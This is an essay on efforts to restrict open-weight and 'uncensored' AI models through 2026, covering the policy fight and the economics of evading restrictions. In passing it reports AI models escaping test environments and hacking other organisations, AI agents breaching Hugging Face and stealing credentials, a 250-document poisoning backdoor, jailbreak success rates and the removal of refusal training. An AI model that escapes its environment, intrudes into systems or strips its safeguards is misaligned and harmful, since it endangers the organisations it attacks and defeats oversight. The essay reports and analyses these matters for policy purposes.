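People who publish an "uncensored" model know that its developer trained it to refuse certain requests, and they are offering a version that doesn't. They aren't necessarily breaking a rule. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* points out that Alibaba's Qwen, one of the most frequently modified model families, has an open-source licence without behavioural clauses. Uncensored models show how many people reject a developer's safety training, a larger group than those who violate a licence.

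For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models with labels such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts, as of September 2025. These were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time. He could trace 43.1 million downloads of them in total, close to the 38.4 million for a single popular small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

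Downloads also don't reliably show how many people use a model. Someone who starts a fresh cloud server every day may download the same model each time, and a company that hosts a model for thousands of customers may download it only once. Such hosting seems to have been rare for uncensored models, since Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many providers. His search terms also included "roleplay", which probably caught some models whose refusals had not been removed.

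*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a more recent count by the security firm 10a Labs, found 3,471 original modified models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a simpler tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The numbers are approximate because the firm used a language model to sort the repositories and didn't have people check the results. They also can't be compared directly with Sokhansanj's, because the two searches used different terms and rules.

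Both studies found that a few accounts do most of the distribution. Sokhansanj's top 20 accounts served 85.8% of the downloads. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, most of whom had published only one model, but three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those three later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account, and believes copies of the models survive elsewhere.

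It's much harder to find out what people do with these models. They run on the user's own computer and don't need an internet connection, so their developers can't monitor how they're used, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could have been harmless or harmful. Anyone can find these models on Hugging Face and GitHub, though one congressman spoke of "kind of the black market" after a demonstration for members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026.

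### People who ask first, and platforms that say no

Many people accept a developer's conditions to get a model. Some developers on Hugging Face "gate" their models by requiring users to accept conditions, and sometimes share personal information, before downloading them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They looked more closely at 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Within this group, gated models had essentially no share of downloads up to 2022 and about 3.6% in 2025. Two thirds of that 3.6% went to models that only required users to accept conditions, and the rest to models that also required them to share information.

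Those users accepted at least a small inconvenience even though hundreds of thousands of ungated models were available. That isn't strong evidence that they fully accepted the terms, because clicking "I agree" takes almost no effort and the download records don't show whether anyone kept to the terms afterwards. The records also don't show how many people gave up at the gate or looked for another copy. Sokhansanj points out that copies of gated models reposted by others on Hugging Face often have no gate.

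Platforms also set limits. In June 2022, Hugging Face restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from one of 4chan's most hateful boards. GitHub's login requirement for the deepfake project in the previous section is a milder example. A platform can act quickly and doesn't need to prove anything in court. But Hugging Face still hosts thousands of models modified to no longer refuse requests, so it evidently doesn't ban models for that alone.

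Some developers have voluntarily delayed their own releases. In August 2019, OpenAI named two teams that had adopted staged releases like its own, one at Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Nobody seems to have counted how often this has happened since. A count would be difficult because a developer who decides not to publish a model usually has no reason to announce it.

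### How much a temporary limit can achieve

The famous cases have the same problem, because a leak makes the news and a model that stays with its approved users for three years doesn't. GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA show how limits can fail and roughly how fast, but not how often.

A limit can fail even when most people respect it. More than five groups copied GPT-2, and the limit failed once one of them published a full-sized version. Persuading developers to accept a limit is therefore most useful while few people have the weights or could afford to train an equivalent. For GPT-2 there were perhaps a dozen such groups, few enough for OpenAI to talk to them. Once the weights are on thousands of computers, plenty of people can still pass them on even if 99% accept the limit.

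A limit that eventually fails can still be worth having if someone uses the time before it does. OpenAI used the nine months before it released the full GPT-2 model to study misuse and work with outside researchers, and it said that publishing the full model would help people detect text written by GPT-2. OpenAI found little misuse, but it's hard to say whether that was because the delay worked or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The limit on LLaMA lasted only a week, which was too short to do much with.

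*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) still recommends research into staged release for open-weight models, because developers can change their plans before the weights are out. The paper cites estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind closed ones; Mozilla's more recent figure is just over four months. Either delay would be long enough to fix many software flaws that a new model can find, if the people responsible for the software get access to the model first. The delay would help much less with a danger that has no quick fix.

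## The arguments over restricting open-weight models in 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces that summer's dispute over open weights to this release. US officials, who had only just begun to restrict closed models, considered acting against open ones too, including by sanctioning Chinese companies they accused of distilling American models.

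On 12 July, Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model clearly better than GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, wanted everyone outside the big closed labs to form a coalition.

Within two weeks, a coalition of 25 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, had issued an open letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights and to avoid "premature restrictions" on them. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than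 270. OpenAI and Google signed over the first weekend, days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or hostile governments. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

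On 4 August, White House officials told AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt from a new programme of voluntary safety tests. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* says the exemption covers Chinese models and calls it a setback for Amodei. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws partly on the Wall Street Journal, says it covers American ones. It adds that the programme applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber skills, and that officials might still review an open model later if its capabilities improved sharply.

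### Does openness spread the economic benefit?

The signatories argue that a startup, hospital or university can build on a published model without paying to train one. It can use a small, cheap model for routine work and save frontier models for hard problems. It also keeps control of its data and can't get locked into one supplier.

One good reason to expect this is that any company with servers can host the same weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Brookings points to another reason, the "harness", which is the software that adapts a model to a particular job, as Claude Code does for programming. A closed model's provider will build only a few harnesses, while anyone can build and sell one for an open model.

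A US House report published in November looked at three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the companies told investigators that cost was a major part of the appeal, since American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token (the short unit of text by which providers charge). Airbnb also valued being able to adapt the models freely. But the investigators chose these companies because they used Chinese models, and the report didn't calculate what it costs a company to run a model on its own servers.

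There is less evidence for the whole economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute, so they relied on comparisons, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Amodei still accepted most of this part of the letter and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

The policy writer Dean Ball argues that open weights undercut the investment that pays for frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers who switch to open models have decided the best model isn't worth the extra money, which is ordinary competition. It adds that Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will wipe out the investment needed to reach it. But those two claims seem compatible. New drugs are valuable, yet companies would spend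 less on developing them if rivals could sell copies after four months, which is one reason governments grant patents. Whether AI works the same way depends on how much a developer can earn from a model before an open one catches up.

The economic argument is also weaker for the most capable models than for open models in general. If organisations should use small, specialised models for everyday tasks, as the signatories recommend, a rule covering only frontier models would preserve most of the benefit. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, disputes this, arguing that if frontier models become indispensable, workers, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent them from a handful of companies. That would be a serious disadvantage, but it depends on how far behind the open models are and how much the difference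 matters in ordinary work.

### Is it risky to depend on a few closed providers?

The signatories also argue that closing a model does not by itself make it safe. People can still break into it or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If a few providers supply everyone, each of them is a single point of failure.

Recent events support this. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its customers learned that a government order could cut them off overnight. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the government had in effect found a kill switch, which gave people abroad a reason to avoid American AI. Developers have also failed to contain closed models. Lambert points out that outsiders got into Anthropic's Mythos while it was still in a small private trial, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that their models escaped test environments and hacked other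 organisations.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since researchers can study and modify open-weight models much more freely than closed ones.

A central provider, however, can see what its customers are doing and act on misuse, which nobody can do for a model running on a private computer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

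Open-weight models also leave users dependent on a few developers. Just Security notes that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train such models. The best open ones come from a handful of Chinese companies, and R Street reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did impose limits, people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, but those models would gradually become outdated. Open weights therefore protect users well against suddenly losing a model, but much less if its developer stops releasing new ones.

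### Does outside scrutiny make models safer?

The signatories expect open models to benefit, as open-source software does, from having many people look for flaws. A broad community could examine how the models behave, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

Outsiders have found many problems in open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute describes 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When testers used common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws if the prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet, even when the subject was irrelevant to the task. Özcan and her co-authors mention a scanner called Guardian, which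 has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models on Hugging Face.

Finding a flaw in an open-weight model doesn't get rid of it, though. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a fix and most users want to install it. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a fixed version, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old one.

Weights are also much harder to inspect than code. Research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which the Manhattan Institute cites, found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a hidden weakness in a language model. Users of an open-weight model usually can't see the training documents, and they may never type the words that trigger the weakness. No public evidence shows that any government has planted one in a Chinese model, but outsiders can't rule it out from the weights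 alone. They would have a better chance of doing so with a fully open-source release, which includes the training data.

Amodei didn't accept that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Neither he nor the signatories offered much evidence, though he mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. CAISI's tests suggest that poor safeguards are partly the developer's choice. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, was at least as good as every DeepSeek model at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent. That result is useful to people who want to run a secure model, but it isn't evidence of how gpt-oss would behave if someone deliberately retrained it.

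### Do defenders need models as capable as the attackers'?

The signatories' last argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to attacks. Hugging Face, one of the original 25 signatories, had just faced this situation.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. To find out what had happened, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but this meant sending large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' filters blocked because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

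The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company. Fortune (2026) identifies the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face had access to these models, so Philip Rathle's claim that it couldn't get access to good enough ones isn't quite right.

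This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model without a provider's filters, but weaker evidence that they need open weights as powerful as the attacker's model. Hugging Face managed with a public model even though OpenAI's agents ran partly on an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A verified-access scheme could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had joined it before the attack, but Hugging Face's data would still have gone to an outside provider. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a model ready on their own servers.

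Restricting the best model may not keep its cyber skills away from anyone for long. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. R Street reports that within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code using several older open-weight models together. It's easier to find flaws in code where someone has already found them, so the firms may not have matched Mythos completely. Attackers could use the same method. R Street also reports that hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to remove the safety controls from GLM-5.2.

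Even if openness helps defend software, which a company can patch on millions of computers overnight, it may not help defend against disease. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and treatments take years to develop and distribute. Giving both sides the same model would then help the attacker much more than the defender.

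The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that getting written information isn't the hard part of making a biological weapon. An attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, equipment and materials, and has to get past companies that check orders for dangerous DNA. Closed models can give much of the same written help through their APIs. These obstacles are real, and governments can strengthen some of them whatever they decide about AI. But a model that could coach a beginner through laboratory work would make practical skill less of an obstacle, and a closed provider can at least notice and ban a customer who keeps asking for such help.

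The letter's passage on defenders covers cybersecurity but not biology. Amodei presented his point as a worry that should be settled by testing. Özcan and her co-authors compared two earlier reviews, by the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both found that an attacker using the AI of the time would still need a lot of biological expertise. They differed on how urgent the problem was, and both predate the models of 2026.

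### Who speaks for the open-source community?

Most of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make the chips needed to run models. Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for a fee. Replit, Perplexity and many others build products on models and would like to pay less for those models. DoorDash, which sends some of its internal work to Kimi, also signed.

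Closed providers have interests too. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Lambert makes the same accusation against Anthropic, which has accused Chinese competitors of distillation and, he says, would benefit greatly if the government banned them. The Next Web considers Anthropic's position coherent but "extremely convenient", and notes that the company has a direct commercial grievance, since the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. Lambert isn't neutral either, because Interconnects also signed the letter.

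Someone's motive for making a claim is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. For example, a chip company's commercial interests don't affect whether a model would help someone spread a virus. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim, so Lambert's complaint that Anthropic has published very little technical evidence about distillation is fair. OpenAI signed the letter even though most of its business is closed models. Perhaps it believed the arguments, or perhaps it had little to lose by signing, since the letter didn't commit anyone to publish anything.

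The letter has support from people who don't sell AI models. A Techdirt writer (2026) called it "exactly correct" out of concern that a few giant companies could control AI as they came to control much of the web. Simon Willison, an independent developer, thought it was reasonable to worry about a ban after what had happened to Fable 5.

The later list also includes the research group EleutherAI, and Ollama and LM Studio, whose software many hobbyists use to run models at home. But the signatories are all organisations, and none is a university. The Open Source Initiative isn't on the list and made its own statement. The letter is therefore strong evidence of what the businesses around open models want, but little evidence of how volunteers who fine-tune models would respond to a rule.

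### The employees' letter

On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 names by 2 August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI would soon speed up its own development until nobody could understand or control the results.

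The AI leaders weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes them as reasoning that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

The two letters overlap more than The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* suggests by presenting them as opposites. OpenAI signed the first and officially endorsed the second, and someone can consistently believe that people should be able to download current models and that new ones shouldn't arrive too fast. The two positions conflict once somebody has to enforce a slower pace, because governments would then need to slow open-weight developers too, including Chinese ones, or the closed labs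 would be holding back while others caught up.

Critics made this point at once. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the companies could just stop. That is harder to answer for the chief executives who signed than for their staff. Meta's chief scientist signed the statement on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, complained that rival labs' talk was full of doom. In September, on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Lambert argued that nobody can measure where the frontier is, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

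The employees signed as individuals, so their statement is better evidence of what people inside the labs think than a company's signature would be. It provides little evidence of the open-source community's views, because most of the signers work for companies whose best models are closed.

### Terms that both sides might accept

Hardly anyone in the public debate defends a blanket ban on open weights, and the serious proposals are all narrower. Amodei rejects a blanket ban, and Lambert and Xu (2026) called the idea a grave mistake in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a month before the letter. Even a ban on Chinese models alone would be hard to define. The Atlantic Council asks whether it would cover an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or a version that an American startup has improved.

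Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model to undergo compulsory tests for cyber, biological and control risks before release, wherever it comes from and whether or not its weights are open. The signatories of the open-weights letter favour rigorous evaluation but didn't say whether it should be compulsory. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that frontier models should be open by default, but accepts that developers could be required to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with government testers and explain the decision to release. It supports restricting a model only if the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. Amodei, by contrast, has proposed an agency that could halt a dangerous release. The two sides disagree less about whether to test models than about what should happen when a model fails.

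In August, the White House refused to include open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. Tech Policy Press published a case for including them, which discusses the common objection that tests are pointless because users can remove a model's guardrails. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. His demonstration showed that the model no longer refused, but not that its answer would have worked. This is a good reason for testers to remove the guardrails themselves and measure what the model can then do.

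**Some proposals would exempt less capable models.** At a White House meeting in June, a representative of Reflection AI, an American open-model company, argued for exempting open models based on their capabilities. Amodei would also exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities. The August framework exempts all open models for now, regardless of capability.

Agreeing on the principle is easier than agreeing on where to set the threshold. The AI Frontiers commentary warns that with a threshold, a slight improvement to a model can suddenly expose its developer to liability it can't predict. Lambert expects the government to raise the threshold more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed labs are better at lobbying. If he's right, an exemption that starts out fair could leave open models at a lasting disadvantage.

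**Release in tiers.** Özcan and her co-authors propose vetting people before they can download a model's weights, and want government safety institutes to set the danger threshold for the scheme. Researchers who aren't approved for a download could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and her co-authors concede that the scheme would need funding, and that some future models may be too dangerous to release in any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

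Developers have accepted a simple version of this for themselves. By August 2025, OpenAI was publishing an open model weaker than its best closed one, and Meta had suggested it might keep its most capable future models closed. DeepSeek's newer policy also ties release to capability. The AI Frontiers commentary objects to this emerging consensus because it would keep open models permanently behind the frontier.

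The Manhattan Institute proposes giving closed labs antitrust relief in exchange for scheduled open-weight releases. The labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which can stop competitors from working together, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, any lab that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases, which now come irregularly.

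This seems the most promising bargain for open-source developers, because it would give them new models as well as limits. But the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that they damaged the lab's business. The Institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions is narrow. Because Chinese models are only a few months behind, a lab would have to publish a fairly recent model, and labs already avoid opening even their older ones, partly for fear of distillation. None of the leading labs appears to have publicly accepted the bargain.

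Lambert thinks that only a global agreement could limit open models, and that governments aren't close to reaching one. If America banned a model and China didn't, criminals could still get it. Amodei agrees that tests would need to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too.

They disagree about what to do until then. Amodei would restrict chips and distillation. Lambert thinks labs should protect their own APIs, and that open-source supporters shouldn't concede anything on distillation. He would rather see American companies publish models as good as the Chinese ones, so that politicians stop treating open weights as a Chinese threat. The open-weights letter defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts targeted action against unlawful copying. Amodei said he agreed with that part.

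### What changed after October

By the end of November, the US government still hadn't restricted open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were considering a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese models. They hoped to discourage the use of these models without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support.

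The House report on Chinese models recommended action on chips and distillation, and urged the United States to build up its own open-weight models. Uren thought building up American models was a great idea, but found the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". Lambert had also called for American open-weight models in July, and American companies have since become more active. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection's Beam are open-weight, and Lambert (2026) discussed Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, in *Podcast #21* at the start of December.

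Amodei made some progress on chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive had led the open-weights letter, also increased bipartisan support for tighter controls.

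Congress may reconsider compulsory testing now that Democrats have won majorities in both houses. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents and to require audits when companies use AI to build better AI. A group of business leaders went further and asked for a power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Neither proposal had become law by December, when DeepSeek published its own conditions for releasing weights.

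## How demand changes the incentive to evade or switch

Most of the rules that governments and developers considered in 2026 would leave somebody without a model they wanted. What that person does next depends partly on whether they accept the rule and partly on what they would gain by breaking it. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else (Becker, 1974). On this view, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose, and not necessarily in their motives.

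### Obeying, evading and switching

By Becker's reasoning, someone shut out of an AI model will evade the restriction if:

value of the restricted model − value of the best lawful substitute > cost of evading + (chance of getting caught × loss if caught)

Both values are what the user gets out of a model after paying for it.

A hypothetical small software firm would get $10,000 a year out of a restricted model and $7,000 out of the best model it can lawfully use. It could rent an account from someone with access for $1,000. It puts its chance of getting caught at 5%, and getting caught would cost it $20,000 in fines and lost contracts. Evading would gain the firm $3,000 and have an expected cost of $2,000 ($1,000 for the account plus 5% of $20,000), so the firm evades.

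Suppose a developer publishes a better open-weight model, worth $9,000 to the firm. Evading would now gain the firm only $1,000 more than using the open model and would still cost $2,000, so the firm switches to the open model and breaks no law. With these numbers, it would stop evading once the open model was worth more than $8,000.

A rule can fail because users evade it or because they switch to another model, and preventing one does not prevent the other. Switching defeats the rule's aim only if the substitute has the dangerous capability. A government worried about a model's ability to break into networks still achieves its aim if a firm switches to one that writes software just as well but is very poor at attacks. Such a substitute may be hard to find, though, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

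The incentive to evade a restriction depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best unrestricted alternative, so the model's popularity is a poor guide to that incentive. Even if millions of people wanted the model, hardly any would bother to evade the restriction if the alternative were nearly as good.

To stop the firm in the first example, an enforcer could raise the chance of catching it above 10% or raise its loss if caught above $40,000. Either works equally well if the firm cares only about its average loss. A bigger fine looks cheaper because catching people takes staff. Becker noticed that governments that caught few criminals often punished those few very harshly. But he also reported that judges commonly believed the chance of conviction deters people more than the severity of the sentence does. A $40,000 fine also does little to deter a hobbyist who can't pay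 it.

Tyler's survey in Chicago found that the expected chance of punishment made little difference to whether people broke everyday laws. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that both the chance and the severity of punishment mattered. Both results can be true because littering and burglary are very different offences. Becker also allowed for conscience by including a person's willingness to break the law among the things that determine how many offences they commit, and he thought education might reduce that willingness.

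Acceptance raises the cost of evading. If the firm's owner thinks the rule is legitimate, breaking it might bother her as much as losing $1,500 would. Evading would then cost her $3,500 for a gain of $3,000, so she would obey without any extra policing. But strong demand can outweigh her scruples. If a new version of the restricted model were worth $20,000 to her and the substitute were still worth $7,000, the enforcer would have to catch her more than half the time to deter her.

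The calculation fits ordinary customers better than the people a safety rule mainly targets. A gang that expects to make millions from ransomware has far more to gain from the best model than an ordinary customer does, and it doesn't care whether a substitute is lawful. It is good news if nearly all of a provider's customers respond to a restriction by moving to another lawful product, but that is very little evidence of how the gang would respond.

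### When enforcement raises spending

Enforcement also affects the people who supply the evaders. Becker, Murphy and Grossman analysed this in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), with illegal drugs as their main example. In their basic model, many sellers compete and each unit costs the same to supply. Police raise that cost by seizing drugs and punishing sellers, who also have to spend money to avoid being caught. The sellers pass the whole increase on to buyers.

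What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic if the elasticity is between 0 and −1, so that buyers cut back by proportionally less than the price rises. For small changes:

percentage change in total spending = (1 + elasticity) × percentage change in unit cost

Suppose enforcement raises the price by 20%. At an elasticity of −0.5, buyers purchase about 9% less, but they pay so much more for each unit that total spending rises by about 10%. At an elasticity of −2, they purchase about 31% less and total spending falls by 17%. (The formula gives −20% in the second case because it is only approximate for a change this large.)

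In a competitive market, sellers' costs roughly equal what buyers spend. When demand is inelastic, a crackdown raises total spending even as it reduces consumption, so more resources go into the illegal trade. Enforcement also costs the government more, because consumption hardly falls and most of the trade still has to be policed.

Becker and colleagues say there are no reliable estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs, but that the available ones cluster around −0.5. At that elasticity, they calculate that prohibition is worthwhile only if a drug does more than twice as much harm to others as it is worth to its users, even if enforcement costs the government nothing. If enforcement removes a unit that sells for $100, the user loses $100 of value and suppliers' total costs rise by $100, so removing it must prevent more than $200 of harm to others.

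There seems to be no good estimate of the elasticity of demand for a restricted AI model, and it would depend on how many models the rule covered. Demand for any one model is probably elastic, since customers can move to a rival, but demand for capable AI in general is probably much less so. A rule that covers one model should therefore be fairly easy to enforce, because people can switch instead of evading it, but it may achieve little for the same reason. A rule that covers every comparable model could achieve much more, but it removes the lawful substitutes and gives people a stronger reason to evade it.

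Drugs are a poor comparison for model weights. Somebody has to produce and smuggle every gram of cocaine, and the police can destroy what they seize. Once a model's weights have leaked, the next copy costs almost nothing, as with pirated music, and enforcement does little to raise that cost. There may also be no illegal revenue, since people shared LLaMA for free.

Becker and colleagues recommend concentrating on the weaker suppliers, because driving them out raises the price, while pursuing the most efficient ones mostly wastes money. But a single remaining uploader of model weights can supply everyone, so driving out the weaker ones achieves almost nothing. In his original essay, Becker also asked how many offences a society should tolerate, given the cost of preventing them. The number is clearly above zero for shoplifting, but it may be close to zero for leaks of a dangerous model's weights,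 because the first leak does most of the damage.

Hosted access is more like the drug market, because resellers have to replace each account the provider closes. Chips are even more like it, because smugglers have to move them physically. Running a model costs money each time, even when the weights are free, but too little to deter a serious attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

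Becker and colleagues argue that taxing a legal drug could reduce its use more than banning it would, because legal sellers who paid the tax could still undercut illegal ones. Verified access might work similarly. The identity check is a nuisance, like a tax, but a user who can pass it has less reason to rent somebody else's account. Verified access does not bring back users who would fail the check.

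They also think that campaigns to persuade people not to use an illegal good can pay for themselves, because lower demand saves on policing. An American bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would do something similar for substitutes for American models. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which strongly opposes the bill, it would require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. If the warnings worked, fewer Americans would switch to Chinese models. But the alternatives to the best American model would also become less attractive, so people would be more tempted to evade any limit on it.

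### How much time a limit buys

The incentive to evade a given restriction weakens as open-weight models improve. It is strongest when a provider first withholds a model, because nothing else is as good. A few months later, an open-weight model may match it. Once one does, hardly anyone needs to evade the restriction, which no longer keeps the capability out of reach. The open-weight lag is a rough measure of how long this takes, and so of how long a limit on closed models can delay access.

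The research organisation Epoch AI tracks how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, using an index that combines many tests of ability. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its separate estimates for particular skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a page by the software developer yaroslavvb (2026), makes a similar comparison using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

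AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed study of cyber skills. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, some within a data analyst's ability and others requiring an expert, and on simulated company networks. One network required a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the long attack.

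| Estimate | Published | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

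AISI put the cyber gap at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch used different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so its October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Open models do seem to be further behind on cyber skills than overall, which is encouraging for anyone restricting a closed model because of those skills. None of these tests measures how much a model could help with a biological weapon.

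All the estimates describe past lags between closed and open models. On the index that yaroslavvb used, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 scored 60, and that lag doesn't show how long open models would take to reach 60. AISI similarly warns that its results don't predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had ever seen.

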